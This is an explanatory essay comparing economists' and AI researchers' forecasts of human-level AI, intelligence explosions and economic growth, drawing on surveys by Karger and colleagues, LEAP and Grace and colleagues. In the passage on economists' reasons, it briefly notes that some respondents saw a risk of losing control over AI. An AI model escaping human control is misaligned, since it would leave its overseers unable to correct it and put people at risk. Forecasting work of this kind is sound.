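# Human-level AI and slow economic takeoff: why experts who expect the first may also expect the second

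## What is being forecast, and what counts as a slow takeoff?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all the work people do, at least as well and about as cheaply. An economic takeoff is a lasting rise in economic growth to well above its historical range. Many economists forecast growth within that range for decades, even when asked to assume very capable AI. Since the 1960s, however, some researchers have argued that machines with human abilities would speed up science and technology, which makes it seem natural to expect a takeoff soon after such machines arrive.

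In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, with automated researchers finishing years of work in months or days and robots able to help in any home or factory. Under this "rapid" scenario, the economists' median forecast for US growth in 2045–49, fifteen years or more later, was 3.5 percent a year. That is one percentage point above their unconditional forecast of 2.5 percent, which assumes no particular scenario.

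The economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14 percent chance on average, so few of them think AI that capable is close. But the cost of AI can't explain the low growth figure, because Karger and colleagues counted a capability as achieved only if AI could deliver it as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. They did remind respondents that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use.

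### What the forecasts measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year, and economic growth is its yearly increase after adjusting for inflation. The global equivalent of GDP is gross world product. Some growth comes from having more workers or more capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. Economists credit the rest to total factor productivity (TFP), the output gained from better methods and technology. A bakery that gets twice the bread from the same oven and baker has doubled its TFP, while one that doubles its output by adding a second oven and a second baker has no TFP growth. AI could raise GDP by improving methods or by adding a vast stock of machines that amount to extra workers.

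Human-level AI is harder to pin down, because each survey defines it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in which the median expert date is 2050, uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The definition leaves out most of what builders, cooks and nurses do, and it includes systems so expensive that few employers would have reason to replace workers with them. These two features would be enough to explain why AGI in this sense could arrive without much growth.

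### The wait, the climb and the lag

Much of the confusion about takeoff comes from failing to distinguish three periods: the time until human-level AI, the time from human-level AI to AI vastly better than any person, and the lag between when capable AI exists and when economic growth rises. A forecast of one settles very little about the others.

A short climb is usually called an intelligence explosion, meaning that AI progress accelerates sharply because AI does the research that improves AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe it as years of advances compressed into months or less. They consider it a real possibility and want governments to prepare. But they also say that even AI that is superhuman across the board might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments take time, specialised materials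 need supply chains, and new technology has to satisfy regulators. A reader could therefore accept their case for a short climb and still expect a long economic lag.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, is an example of a forecast in which everything goes quickly. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the research effort that AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year. Once the two are of similar size, total effort would grow at roughly the AI rate. The paper concludes that a century's worth of technological progress would probably fit into less than a decade, followed by an explosive expansion of industry, though fields that depend on slow or costly experiments would speed up less.

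The economist Robin Hanson expected a long wait for human-level machines, then rapid economic growth almost as soon as they arrived. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, he guessed that copying the human brain in software offered the best chance of building them within a century. Once they existed, he thought, the world economy might double every week to every month. In his view, machines would only need to match people at most mental tasks for this to happen, not surpass them.

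The economists in the rapid scenario are close to Hanson's opposites. They were handed a short wait and answered with a long lag.

These periods can also overlap. If AI well short of human level is useful enough to speed up the economy, growth may take off before human-level AI arrives.

### What the growth rates amount to

Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate lead to large differences in output over time. Output growing at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, with *g* written as a decimal (0.025 for 2.5 percent).

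| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after 25 years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.9 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 2.4 |
| 15% | 5 years | 33 |
| 30% | under 3 years | about 700 |

The extra percentage point of annual growth in the economists' rapid scenario would leave output more than a quarter larger after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. But that is still far below what economists call explosive growth, which is around ten times the recent rate (roughly 20 to 30 percent a year or more).

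Published scenarios cover this whole range. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several of them against a historical trend of 2.07 percent a year for world output. In the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's scenario, growth reaches 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. A baseline AGI scenario has 18 percent. Goldman Sachs estimates that widespread adoption would add a total of 7 percent to world GDP over ten years, and a study by the economist Daron Acemoglu implies about 0.12 percent a year. These figures don't really conflict, because Acemoglu was estimating the effect of realistic near-term adoption, while Aschenbrenner was imagining far more capable machines.

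### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the central argument early. Good (1962) supposed that someone could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. It would then be possible, at many times the expense, to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more money, one with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. The result would be an "explosive development in science".

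Good's better-known version appeared in 1965. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) quotes his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that such a machine would be built within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth). He was wrong about the date, but that tells us little about whether such a machine would lead to the explosion he described. His argument was about intelligence, and he did not attach a growth rate to the explosion.

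Hanson's argument, by contrast, was about the economy from the start. By the historical estimates he used, world output doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. Each earlier change of era had multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. Hanson said another change of that size would shorten the doubling time to between a week and a month, though his own multiples give roughly three weeks to three months. The pattern comes from only two transitions, and he conceded that it would be foolish to count on it. But he also proposed a mechanism. Factories can turn out machine workers much faster than families and schools can produce human ones. Computing also gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, so machine workers would keep getting cheaper, and an economy full of computers would put more resources into improving them.

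In late 2008 Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts, later collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed over whether a single AI, or a small team with one, could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart's team as a counterexample. In the 1960s it set out to build computer tools that would help it build better tools, and in 1968 it showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it never became radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

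Yudkowsky thought AI would differ in kind from earlier inventions such as farming, science and computers. People couldn't use the gains from those inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms. His 2013 paper compares this to a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. The reaction dies out if the number is below one, builds gradually if it is slightly above one, and explodes if it is far above one. Yudkowsky placed Hanson's economy-wide speedup in the gradual case, while noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description. He also warned that an intelligence explosion is a separate thesis from a general economic speedup, a distinction that later arguments about takeoff have often overlooked.

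Both men expected change faster than anything in history, so neither argued that human-level AI would leave economic growth at 3 or 4 percent.

### Two meanings of "slow takeoff"

In its older sense, "slow takeoff" means that AI itself takes a long time to go from minor influence to overwhelming power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists these definitions alongside a quite different, economic one that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

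Christiano expected to see the four-year doubling first. He reasoned that a cruder version of a technology is easier to build than a polished one, and that a cruder version of powerful AI would have nearly as large an impact. Weaker systems would therefore transform the economy before the strongest ones appeared. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, on a 2021 exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky, describes the same picture, in which GDP has been growing very fast for several years by the time AGI arrives. Yudkowsky thinks the economy may change little before a sudden jump in capability.

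The word "slow" is misleading here. On Hanson's figure, the modern world economy doubles every 15 years, which is growth of less than 5 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore involve growth about four times as fast as the industrial era's, and it would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale if it were over within a few years.

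His test measures how gradually growth accelerates. AI Impacts searched the historical record for cases where world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC, in the millennia around the spread of farming, and any estimate of output for that time is very rough. The Industrial Revolution therefore counts as a slow takeoff by this test.

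The same takeoff can be slow in the technological sense and fast in the economic sense. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this by splitting the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose the AI part begins at a thousandth of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 2.5 percent. Total output rises by about 3 percent in the first year, 11 percent in the second and 81 percent in the third. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but it starts out too small to notice and is nearly half of output by the end of the third year. Someone watching only GDP would be taken by surprise, even though the technology had progressed steadily.

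Economists who forecast a slow takeoff mean a rise in growth that takes decades or stays moderate throughout. At 3.5 percent a year, output doubles in 20 years, five times as long as Christiano's slow case allows. If growth stays at that rate, neither the four-year doubling nor the one-year doubling ever happens, so his test of which comes first doesn't apply. An AI researcher and an economist who both expect a slow takeoff can therefore have in mind growth of 19 percent and 3.5 percent a year, respectively.

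## When do forecasters expect human-level AI, and how much growth do they expect?

Few experts think AI will be as capable by 2030 as the rapid scenario supposes, and most expect AI of that sort decades later.

### Dates for AGI

The most detailed recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public answer the same questions.

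Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists answered two questions about AGI, meaning AI that outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work. They estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this if it happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80 percent. For the year, the median expert gave 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80 percent, and their median year was 2047.

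The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Once that is included, the median answers imply roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. On these numbers, the chance doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s.

Because the definition ignores physical work, the date should be earlier than one for AI that can do essentially every job. But most of the panel has to agree that AGI exists, and people may take years to agree after it arrives, which could make the date later. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Karger and colleagues cite, the median forecast for AI that outperforms people at all tasks was 2047.

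Panelists also rated how much AI will matter by 2040, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, the level of electricity, 24 percent to level 9, the level of agriculture, and 11 percent to level 10, the level of the rise of humans. Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as electricity has little reason to forecast unusual growth, since past growth rates already reflect the spread of electricity. But the experts gave the same chance, 35 percent, to AI mattering at least as much as agriculture, which by Hanson's estimates raised the growth rate many times over.

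The panel already seems to have been too cautious in some of its shorter-range forecasts. The evaluator METR measures the software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled human. The median expert expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, though with a success rate of only 50 percent. The panel might well give earlier dates for AGI if it were asked again. Its next two waves instead covered AI's dangers, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and then its benefits.

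### Who answered the growth survey, and what they had to imagine

The main source on growth is the survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 finished the questionnaire, which took about eight hours. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 AI experts (27 in the AI industry and 25 in AI policy). Of the economists, 43 study growth and technological change, 24 study the economics of AI, and two came from a pool of especially prominent economists that included Nobel laureates. The survey also covered 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

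The response rate was 3 percent, so the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. The economists in the sample were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents. This lowered the headline figure, the economists' median forecast for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario, from 4.0 percent to 3.5 percent.

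Respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030 and judged which one a panel of experts would then pick as the best match:

- In the **slow** scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, but slowly and with occasional help.
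- In the **moderate** scenario, AI handles almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. It can replace nearly all of a company's customer service team and run operational projects lasting several days. Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- In the **rapid** scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and AI agents manage companies as well as highly competent chief executives. Automated researchers produce bespoke cancer cures. A household robot can wash the dishes in any home in the world and fix the plumbing if it breaks along the way.

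In all three scenarios, AI had to be as reliable as a professional and cost no more than one paid a 2025 salary. METR's November figures suggest that AI has met the slow scenario's standard for software four years early.

The economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. The AI experts' averages were similar, at 38.1, 45.9 and 16.1 percent. The superforecasters gave the slow scenario a higher probability than either group, 45.0 percent, and the rapid one a lower probability, 12.6 percent.

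### Growth with and without the rapid scenario

Each respondent forecast average US growth for two five-year periods, once unconditionally and once for each scenario. The table gives the medians, in percent per year.

| Group | 2025–29, unconditional | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, unconditional | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
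| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The unconditional forecasts already include some benefit from AI, since the economists expected only 2.0 percent growth in both periods in the slow scenario. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' unconditional forecast of 2.5 percent for 2025–29 with nine government and private forecasts. Eight of the nine were lower, between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. For the late 2040s they found two other forecasts, of 1.3 and 1.6 percent, both also below the economists' forecast.

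However, readers can learn almost nothing from the unconditional forecasts about what economists think very powerful AI would do, because these forecasts are medians, and a scenario with a 14 percent chance barely moves a median. An economist could expect growth of 30 percent a year in the rapid scenario and still give 2.5 percent as her central forecast overall. Readers can tell whether she expects a takeoff once the technology exists only from forecasts that assume the rapid scenario.

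In that scenario, the median economist gave an 80 percent chance that growth in 2045–49 would be between 1.0 and 7.0 percent. Even 7 percent is far below explosive growth. The AI experts disagreed more among themselves. Their median forecast was 5.3 percent, but a quarter of them gave a central forecast of 10 percent or more. A quarter of the economists gave 4.5 percent or more.

The US economy has grown this fast before. It averaged 4.06 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, and the last decade in which growth averaged more than 3.5 percent was 1992–2001. But the population was growing faster during the post-war boom than it is now, so output per person could still rise faster in the rapid scenario than it did then.

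In the rapid scenario, the economists expected TFP to grow by 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, compared with about 1 percent recently. They expected output per hour in the business sector to grow by 4.0 percent, faster than their forecast for GDP. GDP could grow more slowly partly because fewer people would be working. They expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of this decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

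Two decades after AI has surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, the median economist still expects 55 percent of American adults to be in the workforce, with unemployment at about 6 percent. This is hard to reconcile with machines that replace labour in general. It suggests that many respondents pictured AI as a very good tool that people would keep using, or as a technology that much of the economy would be slow or unwilling to adopt.

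Among the economists, those who expected faster growth also tended to expect AI to replace more workers. About a quarter of the economists expected growth of at least 5 percent in 2025–29 in the rapid scenario. Their median forecast for workforce participation in 2050 in that scenario was 46.6 percent, compared with 58 percent for the other economists.

### The missing fifteen years

The survey is weaker evidence about takeoff than it looks because respondents gave no growth forecast for the fifteen years from the beginning of 2030 to the beginning of 2045. In the rapid scenario, AI reaches its full abilities by the end of 2030, so a takeoff would presumably start during those years. The forecast of 3.3 percent growth is for the period before them, when the technology is still being built.

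Karger and colleagues fill this gap by drawing a straight line between the two growth rates. But some respondents described a different path. One economist wrote that by 2050 AI would already have had most of its effect on the level of output. Another pointed out that growth is fastest while firms are adopting a technology. If they adopted AI in 2040–45 and then ran out of easy gains, growth could be much slower over the next five years. Both economists could forecast ordinary growth for the late 2040s and still expect an earlier boom.

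The survey is good evidence that most economists don't expect explosive growth to be under way twenty years after human-level AI, but weaker evidence that they expect no burst of growth before then.

### The economists' reasons

Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing. Karger and colleagues used a language model to list the reasons, checked and adjusted the list by hand, and used a second model to count how often each reason appeared. The most common themes in what economists wrote about GDP included productivity gains from AI, the historical growth record, delays in adoption, political and economic headwinds, the shrinking workforce, and the possibility of extreme outcomes.

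Economists who expected only modest growth from a transformative technology most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. One wrote that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electric power, but expected AI to spread faster. Some added that the gains would be small in sectors where human labour is the bottleneck.

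Others gave physical reasons. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one economist wrote about the years to 2030. Energy, chips and data centers are in limited supply, and expanding them takes years. Some economists also doubted that any developed country could sustain growth of 10 percent or more, because none ever has.

According to Karger and colleagues' summary, the headwinds respondents listed include trade wars, climate change, political instability, ageing and falling immigration. Some economists thought the rapid scenario would bring its own dangers, such as social unrest, war or the loss of control over AI. A few respondents entered growth of minus 100 percent at the bottom of their range to represent human extinction.

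Several of these reasons explain slow growth in 2030 much better than slow growth in 2050. Fifteen years is long enough to build many power plants, and firms may adopt AI faster than factories adopted electricity if it is already as cheap and reliable as their staff. Ageing and falling immigration slow growth by reducing the number of workers, which would matter much less if machines could do the work. Trade wars and climate change might lower growth by a percentage point or so, but they could hardly offset a tenfold acceleration. The strongest reason to expect slow growth over a longer period is that human labour remains the bottleneck in some sectors.

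One economist, who expected growth of just 1.5 percent by 2030, noted that many uses of a chatbot involve no payment and so don't enter GDP. If AI makes medical diagnoses cheaper, the measured value of that work may even fall. The economist also thought that the profits from AI would go to a small group of people, so consumer demand would grow too slowly to absorb everything the economy could produce.

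For TFP, economists often pointed to the huge investment in data centers and power, which counts as capital and so adds little to TFP even when it raises output. Firms also spend money retraining staff and redesigning processes, and most of that spending doesn't count as investment in official figures. Productivity can therefore look poor for years before the benefits arrive.

The groups gave somewhat different reasons for their forecasts. Superforecasters relied most on the historical growth record, which was not a leading reason for any other group. AI policy experts mentioned the risk of an investment bubble more than others did. Among all respondents, those with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs that would easily outweigh the obstacles to growth. Even the more cautious economists partly agreed, since they saw faster research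 and development as the way AI could add most to growth.

Some economists' forecasts were far more dramatic than the medians. One expected the economy to grow by 3.5 percent a year to 2030 and saw a substantial chance of takeoff between 2030 and 2050, whichever scenario came true. This economist's best case for the late 2040s was growth of 20 percent a year, with "material utopia for all", but they also put the risk of catastrophe by then at 10 percent or more.

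### How a larger panel answered

The LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the same questions in February 2026, which provides a check on the original survey of only 69 economists. The panel's 231 experts thought fast progress more likely than the original respondents did. The median LEAP economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, double the median in the original sample. Their growth forecasts were also a little higher. For 2045–49 in the rapid scenario, the median was 4.0 percent among economists, 5.5 percent among computer scientists and 6.0 percent among AI experts from industry and policy. A quarter of all experts gave a central forecast of 10 percent or more.

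LEAP asked about growth again in June and July 2026, this time for the world rather than only the United States. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results. Advanced economies have grown by about 2 percent a year over the past two decades. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects them to be growing by 5 percent a year in 2050. At that rate, output would double about every 14 years instead of every 35. This is a bigger acceleration than the economists in the first survey expected, but still a slow takeoff compared with explosive growth. The median expert saw a one-in-ten chance of growth reaching 10 percent or more.

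Poorer countries would gain less. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4 percent in 2025, and the median expert expects them to grow by close to 6 percent in 2050 under rapid AI progress, about as fast as they did in the 2000s. Some panelists argued that AI would close off the usual path out of poverty, in which workers move from farms and other low-productivity jobs into better ones. Robots could also make it attractive to bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

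The same experts expect rapid AI progress to greatly improve health. They forecast US life expectancy of 95 years in 2100, ten years more than if progress is slow. They also expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill about 500,000 people in 2050, compared with 1.65 million under slow progress. So they expect AI to change people's lives considerably even while the economy grows at a pace some countries have already reached.

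### Company leaders, and Tyler Cowen

AI company leaders often talk about growth in very different terms. According to a LEAP report quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect AI to end disease, take over entire categories of work and, by the 2030s, "supercharge GDP growth".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, imagined growth of 30 percent a year. That is about nine times what the median economist expects for 2025–29, even in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 6 percent among their economists and about 7 percent among their AI experts.

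The surveyed AI experts' forecasts are thus much closer to the economists' than to Aschenbrenner's, although half of these experts work in the industry. The sample is small and may not include the people with the boldest expectations. But it suggests that the industry's most quoted forecasts are not typical of people who work on AI.

Company leaders know the technology best and see new models first, which is a good reason to trust their views on how soon AI will become very capable. They also have a commercial interest in high expectations, since they need investors to pay for their data centers. Neither fact does much to settle how much growth to expect. Economists were asked to assume very capable AI in the rapid scenario, and they still forecast 3.5 percent growth. Most of the disagreement in the survey was over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less was over the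 speed of AI progress.

In April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen described OpenAI's o3 model as AGI, using the term much more loosely than LEAP does. Yet that January, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he had guessed that AI would add only about half a percentage point to annual economic growth. He argued that the parts of the economy that are bad at using AI would hold back the rest, and that people would be the main bottleneck.

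Cowen's half a point is half of what the economists' median forecast adds to annual growth in the rapid scenario. An extra half point a year would leave output about 13 percent larger after 25 years. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen writes with Alex Tabarrok, describes the survey by Karger and colleagues as the best set of estimates available for some time to come.

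## Do AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion after human-level AI?

Economists were asked how very capable AI would affect growth, while AI researchers were asked what would happen to technology once machines can do everything people do. The typical researcher thinks a dramatic speedup in technological progress is likely within thirty years of that point but unlikely within two years.

The main evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), a survey of 2,778 researchers with recent papers in leading AI venues. The survey took place in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so it records what researchers believed then. AI Impacts had asked smaller groups nearly the same questions in 2016 and 2022, and comparing the three surveys shows which opinions changed.

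### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

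The table shows the years in which the average of respondents' probabilities reached 10 and 50 percent.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023 the 50 percent date for FAOL was 69 years later than the one for HLMI, which is odd because occupations are made of tasks. A nurse takes blood, lifts patients, notices when someone is getting worse and decides what to do first. If machines can do all of this better and more cheaply than a nurse, they can do the nurse's job. The same goes for every other occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. It might arrive a little earlier, since its definition only requires that people could build the machines.

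The gap was even wider in the earlier surveys, at 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so it isn't a fluke of one sample. The date by which AI researchers expect human-level AI therefore depends heavily on how the term is defined. Both definitions are close to what most people mean by it, but one gives a date within many readers' working lives and the other a date in the next century.

### Why the dates differ

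Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so people answering about FAOL could allow for wars or other disasters. But this difference in wording could explain only a small part of the gap. If a respondent saw a one-in-five chance of a disruption that would block HLMI until after 2047, her chance of HLMI by that year would fall from 50 to 40 percent. That would delay the date by which she sees a 50 percent chance of HLMI, but hardly by seven decades.

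The order of the questions probably mattered more. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and say when that would happen, so they had a specific and very difficult job in mind when they reached FAOL. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so many of them thought work like their own would be among the last automated. Respondents who were asked about HLMI had no such prompt, and could easily agree that machines will do "every task" without thinking of the hardest ones.

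Other answers in the survey support this explanation. Respondents' combined forecasts put the automation of surgeons and of AI researchers later than HLMI, although HLMI by definition includes the ability to do both jobs. So the inconsistency appears when people think about a particular demanding job.

Respondents may also have been thinking about adoption, despite the instruction not to. The word "task" suggests a test that a machine passes or fails, whereas an occupation involves employers, customers, licences and unions. Someone asked when surgeons will be fully automatable may picture the year when hospitals stop hiring them. If respondents did this, the 69 years would partly reflect how long they expect society to take to adopt machines that already work, and AI researchers would share the economists' belief in a long lag. The survey can't show whether they do, because it has no separate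 question about adoption.

At the 10 percent level, the two dates for 2023 are only ten years apart, so the forecasts differ mostly in their later part. The method of averaging may also have widened the gap. Grace and colleagues recorded an answer of "never" as 100 million years. If a quarter of respondents thought that some occupation would never be automatable, the others would have to reach an average probability of 67 percent before the overall average reached 50 percent. A minority of such answers could therefore move the FAOL date by decades.

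Small changes in wording also had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. Answers in the first format implied a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 17 years, while answers in the second implied the same chance within 34 years. Neither the HLMI dates nor the FAOL dates are very reliable to the nearest decade.

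Another estimate is closer to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human-level performance since they joined it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Most respondents also said that progress in their area had sped up during their careers, which would make the date earlier. But AI could reach human level in most areas of research well before it can do every task, because the last few tasks could take much longer than the rest.

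### What researchers expect after HLMI

One of the survey's three questions about an intelligence explosion presented an argument: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" (41 to 60 percent) of being broadly correct.

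The median answer of "about even chance" makes researchers sound more undecided than they were, because it fell between fairly large groups on both sides. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which had the same median, only 21 percent of respondents chose "about even chance", while 46 percent considered the argument unlikely to be correct and 33 percent considered it likely. The 2016 answers were spread in much the same way.

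Agreeing with the argument is also weaker than expecting an explosion. The argument starts from the assumption that AI already does nearly all research, and it says only that progress *could* become ten times faster. The other two questions asked for actual probabilities, on the assumption that HLMI will exist at some point:

| Event | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
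| Global technological progress becomes dramatically faster (for example, ten times) because of machine intelligence | 20% | 80% |
| Machine intelligence is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

These are the medians for both 2022 and 2023. Someone who gives the speedup a 20 percent chance of arriving within two years and an 80 percent chance within thirty is giving it a 60 percent chance of arriving between those dates, and a 20 percent chance of coming later or never. So the typical respondent is fairly confident that technology will accelerate enormously, but doubts that it will happen within two years. If the probability rose evenly between the two dates, it would pass 50 percent about 16 years after HLMI. For AI that is vastly better than people, the same calculation gives about 24 years, which would count as a slow takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

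Respondents thus thought a tenfold speedup more likely than vastly superhuman AI, even though the question counted AI as vastly better if it was only vastly cheaper. At least some of them must think that machines of roughly human ability would be enough to transform technology. In 2008, Hanson had argued the same about the economy.

The typical AI researcher therefore expects much more dramatic change than the economists do. If technological progress became ten times faster and productivity kept pace, US TFP growth would rise from about 1 percent a year to about 10 percent, four times what the economists expected in the rapid scenario. However, the AI researchers weren't asked about productivity or GDP. A researcher could expect ten times as many discoveries each year and still think that most would take decades to affect output.

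The progress that persuaded researchers that HLMI was nearer apparently did little to change their opinions about what would follow it. Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which they gave HLMI a 50 percent chance moved 14 years earlier, with nearly all of the shift between the last two surveys. The median chance they gave to vastly superhuman AI within thirty years rose from 50 to 60 percent over the same period, but the other medians on the explosion questions did not change.

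The stability may also mean that many respondents gave quick answers to a question they had rarely considered. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, compared with eight hours for the economists' questionnaire. Only 8 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, and 10 percent said the same about the social effects of machines smarter than people.

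Some researchers reject the survey's framing. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". His complaint was mainly about the questions on human extinction, but it partly applies to the question about an intelligence explosion too, because respondents read an argument for an explosion and none against it.

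If many others declined for the same reason, the survey would over-represent people who take an explosion seriously. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely in their invitations and paying participants $50. About 15 percent of those they reached responded. People in industry were considerably less likely to respond than academics, so the results may be a poor guide to views at the companies closest to automating AI research.

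### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, reached more of those people. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits. The interviews explain the reasons behind people's opinions much better than a survey can. They can't show how common those opinions are, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and many of them had already published on self-improving AI or were recommended by other participants.

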